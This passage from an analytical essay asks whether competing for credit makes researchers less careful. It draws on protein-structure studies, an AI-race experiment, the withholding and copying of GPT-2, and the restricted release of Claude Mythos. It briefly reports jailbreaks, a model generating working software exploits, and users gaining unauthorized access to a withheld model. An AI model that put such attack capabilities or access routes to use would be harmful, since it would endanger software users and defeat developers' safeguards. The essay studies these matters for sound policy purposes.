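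So in Heesen's model, credit protects the public only to the extent that reviewers catch errors before awarding it. Defenders of the safeguard view can reply that faults in AI are easier to prove than faults in psychology. A failed replication is often inconclusive, whereas anyone with a working jailbreak can demonstrate it. This is a good reply for attacks that succeed, but it helps less when a tester spends months looking for a dangerous capability and finds nothing. That result is as hard to interpret as a failed replication, and probably as hard to publish.

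### Reasons other than credit

Scientists rarely have a single motive. *Funding Science in an Uncertain World* (2024) lists recognition, job security and the thrill of discovery among the forces behind the research that led to mRNA vaccines. Jailbreakers often say they act from curiosity or for fun. Part of Zhang's reason for wanting OpenAI to release its model was a belief in open software, which had allowed anyone with an internet connection to build on the latest research. When Einstein explained his support for the atomic bomb, he spoke of Germany, not of credit for the physics.

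Companies also have commercial motives. An article in Scientific American describes industry as favouring collective goals over individual achievement, which suggests an engineer's wish for credit may have little influence on when a product comes out. Companies can also affect what outsiders do, as Google did by giving free computing to people replicating GPT-2.

If these motives are strong enough without credit, changing the rules for credit would have little effect. A hobbyist who enjoys breaking chatbots would keep doing it without followers, and a company would still release a profitable model even if conferences stopped accepting papers about it. Even a reform that changed many people's minds might not prevent a release, because one person is enough to make something public.

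Suppose each person able to release a dangerous tool has a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and a change in credit rules cuts this to 25%. With two such people, the chance that at least one releases it falls from 75% to 44%. With ten, it falls only from 99.9% to 94%. The change has the same effect on each person in both cases, but the public gains much less from it when many people have the tool.

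The main objection to the minor-motive view is that credit can shape a field even if nobody in it cares about credit. Heesen points out that where credit determines who succeeds, people who rush into print will do better than those who don't, whatever their motives. Over time, hasty researchers would hold more of the jobs and train more of the students. A survey of motives would miss this effect. Defenders of the minor-motive view can answer that this selection needs employers who hire on credit. Universities and many company laboratories do, but a pseudonymous hobbyist has no such employer, and a company may promote the engineers whose products sell.

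### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Many people who work on a risky technology believe it will arrive whether or not they build it. Zhang made the general claim that unless some outside force stops the research, others will independently reproduce any discovery within years, if not months. Some developers of deepfake software reason the same way. If they are right, one person's restraint or desire for credit makes little difference to the outcome.

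Software maintainers were debating a version of this argument in 2026. Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that if one person had found a flaw with AI's help, others could easily do the same, so there was no point in keeping it secret while preparing a fix. Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, noted that other maintainers facing large numbers of AI-assisted reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree.

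Lucas Holt (2026), who maintains a smaller project, objected in the same discussion that someone else could find a flaw, but "that doesn't mean they are actually looking". Attackers are more likely to scan popular software. Holt didn't expect the traditional 90 days of secrecy, but wanted a few days to test a fix. Holt also criticized people who publish a flaw and leave a stranger to deal with it "because you got to find it first". Stanley (2026) agreed, explaining that the original suggestion came from experience with large projects. A short delay can therefore be valuable even if someone else will eventually find the flaw, and the chance that they will depends on how many people are searching.

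Shevlane and Dafoe further object that the people who gain most from a publication are those skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. A less capable group might need the paper even if a government with its own AI researchers does not. Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and ignore the likelihood that a colleague will publish the same thing. If ten teams each publish because the other nine would, each can claim that its choice made no difference, even though all ten together could have prevented the harm.

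That reply works best when the people who could make the discovery belong to one field and might accept a common rule. It is weaker when some of them are outside the field, as Zhang's argument assumes. Zhang wrote that refusing to publish is not enough without some other way of controlling the technology.

A researcher who believes a discovery is inevitable may still care about credit. Expecting others to find the same thing soon may lead them to conclude that publishing is harmless, but under the priority rule it also gives them a reason to publish today. A researcher might therefore say "someone else would have done it" whether they are in a priority race or have no interest in priority.

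### Five questions that divide the three views

1. Does competition for credit make people less careful? Those who worry about priority races expect researchers with close rivals to do hastier work than researchers without them. Defenders of credit expect the fear of exposure to prevent much of this. If credit is a minor motive, a rival should make little difference unless money or something else is also at stake.

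2. Does withholding a model draw people to copy it? The first person to reproduce a famous secret model can expect attention, so secrecy might create a new race. But people may copy the model because they want to use it, or because they object to secrecy, and they might have built something similar anyway.

3. Does publicity for attacks help defenders more than attackers? Schneier's argument depends on companies repairing what researchers expose. If they can't, or if attackers act first, people who seek credit by publishing attacks may do harm even when they mean well.

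4. What drives decisions inside AI companies? Researchers' desire for credit could affect what a company studies and publishes, while managers decide what to release on commercial grounds. If so, changing how researchers earn credit would do little to make releases safer.

5. Can institutions move credit to careful work? Both the critics and the defenders of priority races have reason to think that prizes, publications and jobs for good testing would change what researchers do. People who consider credit a minor motive expect researchers to accept the prizes and otherwise carry on as before.

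## Does competition to be first lower care? The measurements

In most fields it is hard to tell whether scientists with close rivals do hastier work, because nobody records how long each project took or scores the result. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, do both. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Hill and Stein used this archive to test their prediction that scientists rush most on the problems their field considers most important.

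### Contested proteins

Biologists using X-ray crystallography to find a protein's shape grow crystals of it, expose them to X-rays and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Each structure in the archive has several scores. Resolution is the finest detail the X-ray data can distinguish. R-free measures how well the model predicts the tenth or so of the data that the biologists set aside while building it. Another score counts the parts of the molecule that bend at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one quality index. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the structure. This measure omits the months a team spends growing crystals, so they were more cautious about their results on speed.

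They also estimated how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. To do this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure, using only facts available at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of papers already written about it. A statistical procedure picked the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in the structures' citation rankings, but they separated popular targets from obscure ones. The final sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first in the archive for its protein.

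Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the unpromising proteins were in a priority race, compared with roughly 10% of the promising ones. Teams typically took 1.8 years to finish an unpromising structure and about two and a half months less to finish a promising one. The promising structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, about three quarters of the unpromising structures were better than the average promising one.

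Adjusting for the size of the molecules, in case promising proteins are larger and therefore harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap was still about half a standard deviation between projects led by the same scientist, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because careless scientists prefer glamorous proteins. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

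The most useful comparison is with biologists who had less reason to race. Governments funded structural-genomics groups to work through long lists of proteins and make the structures public. These groups published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they lost less if someone else published first. If promising proteins are difficult in some way that size doesn't capture, these groups should have had trouble with them too.

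The quality of structural-genomics groups' work fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation between the same two percentiles of protein promise. In ordinary laboratories it fell by 0.4 standard deviations more. Structural-genomics groups also spent more time on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less, a difference of more than four months. On the least promising proteins, both did work of similar quality. Hill and Stein attribute the extra 0.4 to competition, and consider this estimate conservative because structural-genomics groups may have competed a little as well. The comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty affected both kinds of laboratory equally, which might not be true, since structural-genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

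One result fits this explanation badly. Structures that had actually been in a race were finished about five months sooner than the rest, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the risk of having a rival, and many who worry about one don't have one. Whether a race took place is therefore a noisy measure of how much competition a scientist felt, and noise makes a real effect look smaller.

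To get around this, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because they are more useful in medicine, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. That increase in competition was associated with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. The method works only if competition is the sole reason for the difference in quality. Noise alone can't explain the earlier result, because it should have shrunk the effects on speed and quality in the same proportion, but only the effect on quality disappeared. Perhaps stronger laboratories get into more races, and their skill masks the drop in quality from hurrying.

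Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied the level of competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A random half read that a rival was very unlikely, and the rest read that one was very likely. The first group expected to finish in 17 months and the second in 11. A combined score for the checks they said they would carry out, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing computer code, was only 3.4% lower in the second group. The drop was 5 to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

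They put the same questions to researchers in other sciences and received 8,237 replies across ten fields, none of them computer science. In every field, people given an imaginary rival planned to finish sooner, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. The answers only describe what people said they would do, and only about one in twelve people contacted replied. Scientists may also dislike admitting that they would skip a check, which could explain why planned time fell so much more than planned checks.

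### The cost of repairing rushed work

A blurry structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but drug designers usually need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories in the sample miss that threshold. Other biologists later improve many of the important structures, and these improvements close about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure generally means starting again with new crystals, and the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear.

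Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The low figure assumes 18,963 repeats at $80,000 each, and the high one 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each. The lower part of the range seems more plausible, because the higher count includes every repeated structure, and only 20,420 of them improved on the original and came from outside a race. The cost is about $2.5 billion for those 20,420 structures at Hill and Stein's preferred figure of $120,000 each. Even this may be too high, because some biologists probably repeated a structure because better equipment had become available, and would have done so however careful the original team had been.

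These results are the best evidence that competing for priority makes scientists less careful, but they concern the quality of findings, not the prevention of harm. A poor protein structure rarely endangers anyone. The archive also displays quality scores on each protein's page, so colleagues can see when rushed work is poor. It is much harder for outsiders to see when AI researchers skimp on safety testing.

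Biologists may rush partly because they know little can go wrong, and people might take more care if they thought a mistake could kill someone. But serious stakes don't always prevent mistakes. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which staff accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure.

### What losing a race costs

How much scientists hurry should depend on what they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss with the same archive. The archive keeps each new structure hidden for a few months, usually until the paper comes out. If two teams upload the same protein while both structures are hidden, neither could have copied the other, and the team whose structure becomes public first counts as first. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between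 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

The losers did better than the usual picture of a winner-take-all race suggests. They were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. Of each pair's total citations, the winner received 56% and the loser 44%. Most of the citation gap arose because losers published in less prominent journals. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only about 4%.

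Losing teams whose structures came out within a month of the winner's received about as many citations as the winner, while those eight months behind received about half as many. Some of that difference may arise because weaker teams take longer. Still, the figures suggest that a scientist who loses the race by spending a few extra weeks on checks may give up very little credit.

Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices received 34% fewer. Reputation also mattered, as the Matthew effect would predict. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%, less than the laboratory it had beaten.

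Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists what they expected to happen if a rival published first. The paper reports 822 respondents, of whom between 597 and 768 answered each question, while Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) gives the total as 877. The survey described an excellent project that a competitor had just scooped with a paper in *Science*, so the last column of the table covers only races that involved a top journal and in which the loser was scooped soon after uploading.

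| | What biologists expected | All races in the archive | Races most like the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

A scientist's expected loss from being scooped is the chance of being scooped multiplied by the share of citations lost. The biologists' own estimates put this at about 16% of a winner's citations, but in the archive it was 0.6%, or 1.1% in the races most like the survey. The biologists may have been thinking of other ways to be scooped that the archive doesn't record, such as by a paper on a different protein that makes the same point. Even so, the gap is large, and Hill told Kellogg Insight, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

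Biologists could be rushing because they overestimate how much coming second will hurt them, when it actually does them little harm. AI researchers may overestimate the harm too, but nobody seems to have compared their fears with what happens to them. The biologists' 56-to-44 split of credit may also not apply to AI research, because a second team that solves the same protein helps confirm the answer, while the second person to post a working jailbreak may add almost nothing.

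### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied racing directly through a game in which each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

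In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players earned points each round, which the researchers later exchanged for money. If both chose Safe they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

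Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table applies these rules to a nine-round game, the average length they imply, and gives the points a player could expect.

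| The player's choices | The rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the higher risk levels, two players who always chose Safe would earn far more than two who always chose Unsafe. But when both play Safe, either could take the whole prize with a single unsafe step, at little risk. Both face this temptation, so each has reason to fear falling behind.

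Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the opening round. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

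The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But it played months after the 60% group, and about two thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for the players' characteristics and for their playing in pairs.

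The headline results come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after their original hypotheses had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance, because there are many places to look. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The researchers acknowledge that even the larger figure doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

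The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for each player's opening move and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that didn't. After choosing Unsafe, by contrast, players who were further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. The rules also make the effect of falling behind hard to measure. A player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival, so those who were behind had been the more cautious players, which could hide some of the pressure they felt.

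Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers. This follows from the rules, since both players moved the same number of times and unsafe moves went further than safe ones. It doesn't explain why people took risks, but it illustrates how a race can select for recklessness.

A more basic limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a group that played alone or shared the prize equally, we can't tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. An unsafe move also paid more in its own right, so some people would presumably have chosen it even without a rival.

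The players were racing for money, and each bore the whole risk of their own choices, whereas careless AI developers may mostly endanger other people. The players were also anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect or earn. The game therefore provides little evidence on whether the pursuit of credit causes haste or guards against it.

### What researchers have measured in machine learning

No study seems to measure whether machine-learning researchers work less carefully when racing for credit, but a few studies cover parts of the question.

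*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for simultaneous discoveries among papers at the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025. It searched for pairs of papers from the same year with no shared authors and a very similar influence on later work. Such pairs were about a tenth as common as in physics. The study suggests this is because AI researchers post preprints quickly, so someone who might have made the same discovery reads about it and cites it instead.

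If so, AI researchers may finish the same work at nearly the same time less often than biologists, who often learn of a rival only after completing their own work. But the method misses projects that people abandoned after a competitor's preprint appeared, and papers that the conference rejected. People can also fear rivals even when such ties are rare, as the biologists' exaggerated fears show.

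In interviews reported in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), thirteen computing researchers talked about the fast pace of publication in their field, and some feared that others would scoop them while they waited for a conference or journal. One posted preprints as a way of "putting a time stamp on the idea", and another said that getting a job took three or more papers at top conferences. Posting a preprint could make researchers more careful, because once they have claimed an idea they can take their time over the final version, or less careful, because they can claim credit before anyone has reviewed the work. The interviews record only what people said about their motives, so they don't show which effect is larger.

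*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to check 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal, and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas. At NeurIPS, the number per paper rose over time, even when the system read only the first ten pages of each. Growing competition could explain the rise by making researchers hastier, but so could the field's enormous growth over the same years, which brought in less experienced authors and put more strain on reviewers. The journal, which has no annual submission deadline, had more mistakes per paper than either conference, although its papers may be longer.

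*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argued that authors with strong results felt free to leave out the experiments that would explain those results. The possible causes it listed, which it described as speculation, included complacency, the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers, and incentives that reward short-term success over scholarship.

A direct test would compare how long the same team spent on safety checks when it knew of a close rival and when it didn't, much as Hill and Stein compared different proteins solved by the same scientist. AI companies probably have the records to do this for their own models, but such records may not exist for academics and hobbyists.

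## GPT-2 and the people who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and it could continue a few lines of writing for several paragraphs. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story with a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version with 117 million.

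By the time OpenAI released the largest version in November, three other groups had put models of about the same size online. Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff and several of the people who copied the model, so the episode offers some evidence on whether withholding a model encourages people to copy it.

### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI's staff spent much of 2018 experimenting with GPT-2. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered describing it as "deep fakes for text" and hearing that OpenAI shouldn't release it before the American midterm elections that November. A month or two later, Cameron was in an airport, using it to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the first attempts were. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

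The staff also wanted to set an example. Cameron expected AI to become far more dangerous within about five years and thought researchers should practise withholding work before then, even if doing so looked like a joke in 2019. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong one.

In January 2019, Google researchers wrote a blog post about a design related to GPT-2's and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon have a similar model and would release it in the usual way, so they wanted to speak first and frame the debate. By Cameron's account, OpenAI was racing more for influence over the discussion than for credit. Being first also had a practical purpose, because withholding a model achieves little once someone else has released its equal.

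In May, OpenAI described its policy as a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each before deciding on the next. By August, it had released a version with 774 million parameters.

### Warnings that sound like boasts

Many researchers were irritated. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, "So it's dangerous now." The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language were mostly hostile, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought they were missing the point, because showing that something is possible is often the hardest step.

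Shevlane explains the hostility by arguing that a claim about danger is also a claim about novelty. A developer who withholds a model has to argue that it can do something other available models can't. New and powerful abilities also earn credit in AI research, so researchers heard OpenAI's warning as an attempt to take credit for a breakthrough. Many university researchers already believed that company laboratories marketed their papers better and received more citations than they deserved.

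The way researchers share credit made OpenAI's claim harder to defend. A DeepMind researcher complained to Shevlane that a paper's first and last authors get most of the credit, which discourages large teams from spending years on one project. Progress therefore comes in small steps across many papers, and it is hard to say which step made a model dangerous. GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale.

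OpenAI also narrowed its warning because it needed to show novelty. GPT-2 could help a government sort through large amounts of private text, but existing models such as Google's BERT could do that about as well. OpenAI focused the warning on text generation, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. By this logic, a danger that grows a little with each new model might never justify withholding any of them.

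Shevlane's finding is an interpretation of interviews, blog posts and tweets, and nobody counted how many researchers felt this way. Some critics may have thought GPT-2 was harmless. Others resented that journalists got to try it before researchers did. But Howard's report from the same week supports Shevlane's reading. If Shevlane is right, researchers who worry about their own work face an awkward choice about whether to say so, because their colleagues may mistake an honest warning for self-promotion.

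### Three teams that released copies

Shevlane describes four main attempts to build something like the largest GPT-2.

| Who built it | Announced in 2019 | Value of the computing | What they released before OpenAI's full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | Late May | $35,000 | Code and smaller models in May, largest model in September |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | 6 June | $43,000 | Code, but not the trained model |
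| Two graduate students at Brown University | 22 August | $50,000 | Full-sized model in August |
| Salesforce, a software company (CTRL) | September | Unknown | Full-sized model in September |

The Grover team built a model that wrote fake news so they could study how to detect it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought secrecy was the greater danger because researchers couldn't build defences against a model they couldn't study. Zellers wrote in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy. A serious propagandist would probably have the money to train a larger model anyway.

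Shevlane had the impression that Zellers would have been happy to publish the largest model immediately. Zellers held it back at first because some colleagues thought such models were dangerous, and releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". Concern for colleagues' opinion seems to have delayed a release by a team that didn't share OpenAI's fears. The precaution was loose, though, since the team gave the model to more than 30 research groups and Zellers vetted applicants by looking up their names on Google.

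The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, wanted to show that OpenAI's policy couldn't work. *OpenGPT-2* (2019), which they wrote with colleagues, argued that the policy relied on the model being hard to copy, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it. The paper added that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Much of the students' code came from the Grover team, so that team's release had made the next copy of GPT-2 easier.

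They subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Neither student gave credit as a reason, though showing that a famous secret is easy to reproduce can earn it. They had written to GPT-2's authors several times with technical questions and got no reply, and they never told OpenAI's policy staff what they were planning. By not replying, OpenAI may have lost a chance to dissuade them.

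Salesforce's model, CTRL, was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, but that was less reassuring once CTRL was released. Its makers said that publication let others check their results and build defences, and that scientists couldn't prevent misuse by regulating themselves. They discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

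### Google's free computing

All four groups used Google's cloud computing service, and Leahy and the Brown students paid nothing for most or all of it. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google was advertising its own chips, called TPUs, which competed with NVIDIA's. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to the chips it runs on, so researchers who start with one company's chips tend to stay with them. For a while, TPUs were by far the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2, and Google wanted papers that showed this.

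Gokaslan said Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because they feared a news story about "Google giving out lots of dangerous compute". NVIDIA responded in August by training a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and publishing the code, but not the model. Gokaslan thought a high school student with enough money could then have trained such a model.

Shevlane cites no explanation from Google, so this account of its motives rests mainly on what Gokaslan said and on what a chip seller stands to gain. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of free computing to train ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone more patient could have done it for less than $10,000, and said the students could have found computing elsewhere. Google's help was probably more important to Leahy, who had nearly given up before it arrived.

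### Why Leahy changed his mind

Leahy was an undergraduate who suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed. He called himself a "curious hacker" and was attracted to whatever was off limits. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which probably put off established researchers but made copying it "much cooler". His account is the clearest evidence from anyone who copied GPT-2 that withholding a model can make someone want to reproduce it.

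He started with free access to some of Google's older chips, which had too little memory for the job. When Google's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned what he had been trying to build, and they offered him a far more powerful machine. He read the email during a lecture and was astonished.

On 6 June, Leahy announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He thought most people who responded favoured release. By the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, and some of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark explained how propagandists might use such a model, with examples from Russia's annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards release.

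Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that studies how to make very powerful AI safe. Shlegeris said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that it was more important for researchers to get used to waiting when one of them had safety concerns, before anyone built something dangerous. Leahy changed his mind immediately, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model to himself. He wrote that a career can depend on being first to publish a result, and that nobody should face ridicule for taking longer.

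By then Leahy knew the copy was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) compared it with GPT-2 on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model was no more dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already released. He had let test material mix with the training data and hadn't taken the time to evaluate the model before announcing it. He blamed these shortcuts on "cold feet" about what he had made, not fear of being scooped.

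People who discussed the episode online disagreed about why he decided not to release the model. Some thought it was because important people had taken him seriously, and suspected that he would have released it out of spite if strangers had made the same arguments with insults. They also pointed out that releasing a failed copy would have brought him little glory, whereas publicly holding it back might earn him a place in history. Others replied that OpenAI's staff had been just as respectful as Shlegeris and hadn't persuaded him, and that most of his audience wanted him to release it.

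The order of events suggests that Shlegeris's argument persuaded Leahy. But Leahy already admired the institute and was inclined to respect Shlegeris, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of that respect. Shlegeris also wouldn't have contacted him without the public announcement. It is also unclear how much the model's weakness mattered. Leahy believed its faults were easy to fix and that it could save someone else computing time, so he did give something up, though less than if the model had worked.

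He also told Shevlane that he didn't want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break a new norm. This concern for his reputation may have helped to stop him, although the prospect of attention had helped draw him to the project.

### The unilateralist's curse

Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy kept a comparable model out of malicious hands for about four to seven months. The uncertainty probably reflects how loosely the Grover team guarded its largest model. OpenAI did fairly well compared with earlier predictions. Howard had predicted a delay of at least a couple of months, and a professor at New York University had thought one person could reproduce the results in a month or two.

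Other companies helped OpenAI by holding back their own models. Hugging Face, which supported open research, said it wouldn't release a larger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI after Hugging Face had borrowed so much from its work. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. According to Cameron, NVIDIA kept its model private to avoid bad publicity. These decisions support the view that reputation can act as a safeguard, since it restrained some people who didn't believe the warning.

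But a single release could undo all this restraint. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each act alone, and each judges for itself whether the action would be harmful, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The action can therefore go ahead even if nearly every group correctly judges it harmful and nobody means any harm.

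Suppose that 20 groups could release a harmful model, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that release is a good idea. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 64%. To get that down to 5%, each group's chance of a mistake would have to fall to about 0.25%.

Credit could raise either the number of groups or the chance that each releases the model.

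| Groups able to release the model | Chance that each does | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 40 | 5% | 87% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 40 | 10% | 99% |

The number of groups rises if a model's fame attracts people like Leahy, who might otherwise have worked on something else. Each group's chance of publishing rises if publishing brings followers, citations or a job, and a modest reward may be enough to double it. If the groups' estimates of the harm follow a bell curve centred on the truth, a reward worth a little over a third of a standard deviation of those estimates would raise each group's chance from 5% to 10%.

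The real groups didn't decide independently. Some held back because OpenAI had, which makes a release less likely than these figures suggest. But each release also made further releases more likely. The Grover team pointed to the models already online when it published its largest model in September, and Cameron admitted that such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in November.

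### Withheld models since 2019

OpenAI reported in November 2019 that the machine-written disinformation it feared hadn't yet appeared on public platforms. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a model of that class from scratch then cost about $20. He was discussing an essay in which Clark admitted that people who forecast AI risks had been poor at judging when harms would arrive and how severe they would be. The people who copied GPT-2 were therefore probably right that it wasn't very dangerous. Shlegeris had said much the same, and his case for caution didn't depend on GPT-2 being harmful.

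Staged release didn't catch on. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) explains that companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. But in April 2026, Anthropic, which Clark co-founded with other former OpenAI employees, limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations. Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

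Some people still saw the warning as self-promotion. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), accused Anthropic's founders of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine since GPT-2. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution was probably justified this time. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. Just over a week earlier, the company had filed confidentially to go public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The timing fits Marcus's account, but Anthropic had said from the start that it would release such models once it had suitable safeguards.

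Others set out to show that Mythos wasn't special. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) describes giving small, cheap models some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. All eight models detected the best-known flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE runs its own system for finding vulnerabilities, so it had a commercial interest in the result. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026) objects that the models had a great deal of help, including being told which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Recognizing a flaw under those conditions is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

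AISLE made much the same point as the Brown students, but it reproduced some of the model's results rather than the model itself. Training a leading model now costs far more than a student could expect to receive in donated computing. Getting access to a withheld model can be easier than reproducing it. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. They reportedly used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. They may have been drawn to it because it was off limits, or they may simply have wanted to use the best model available.

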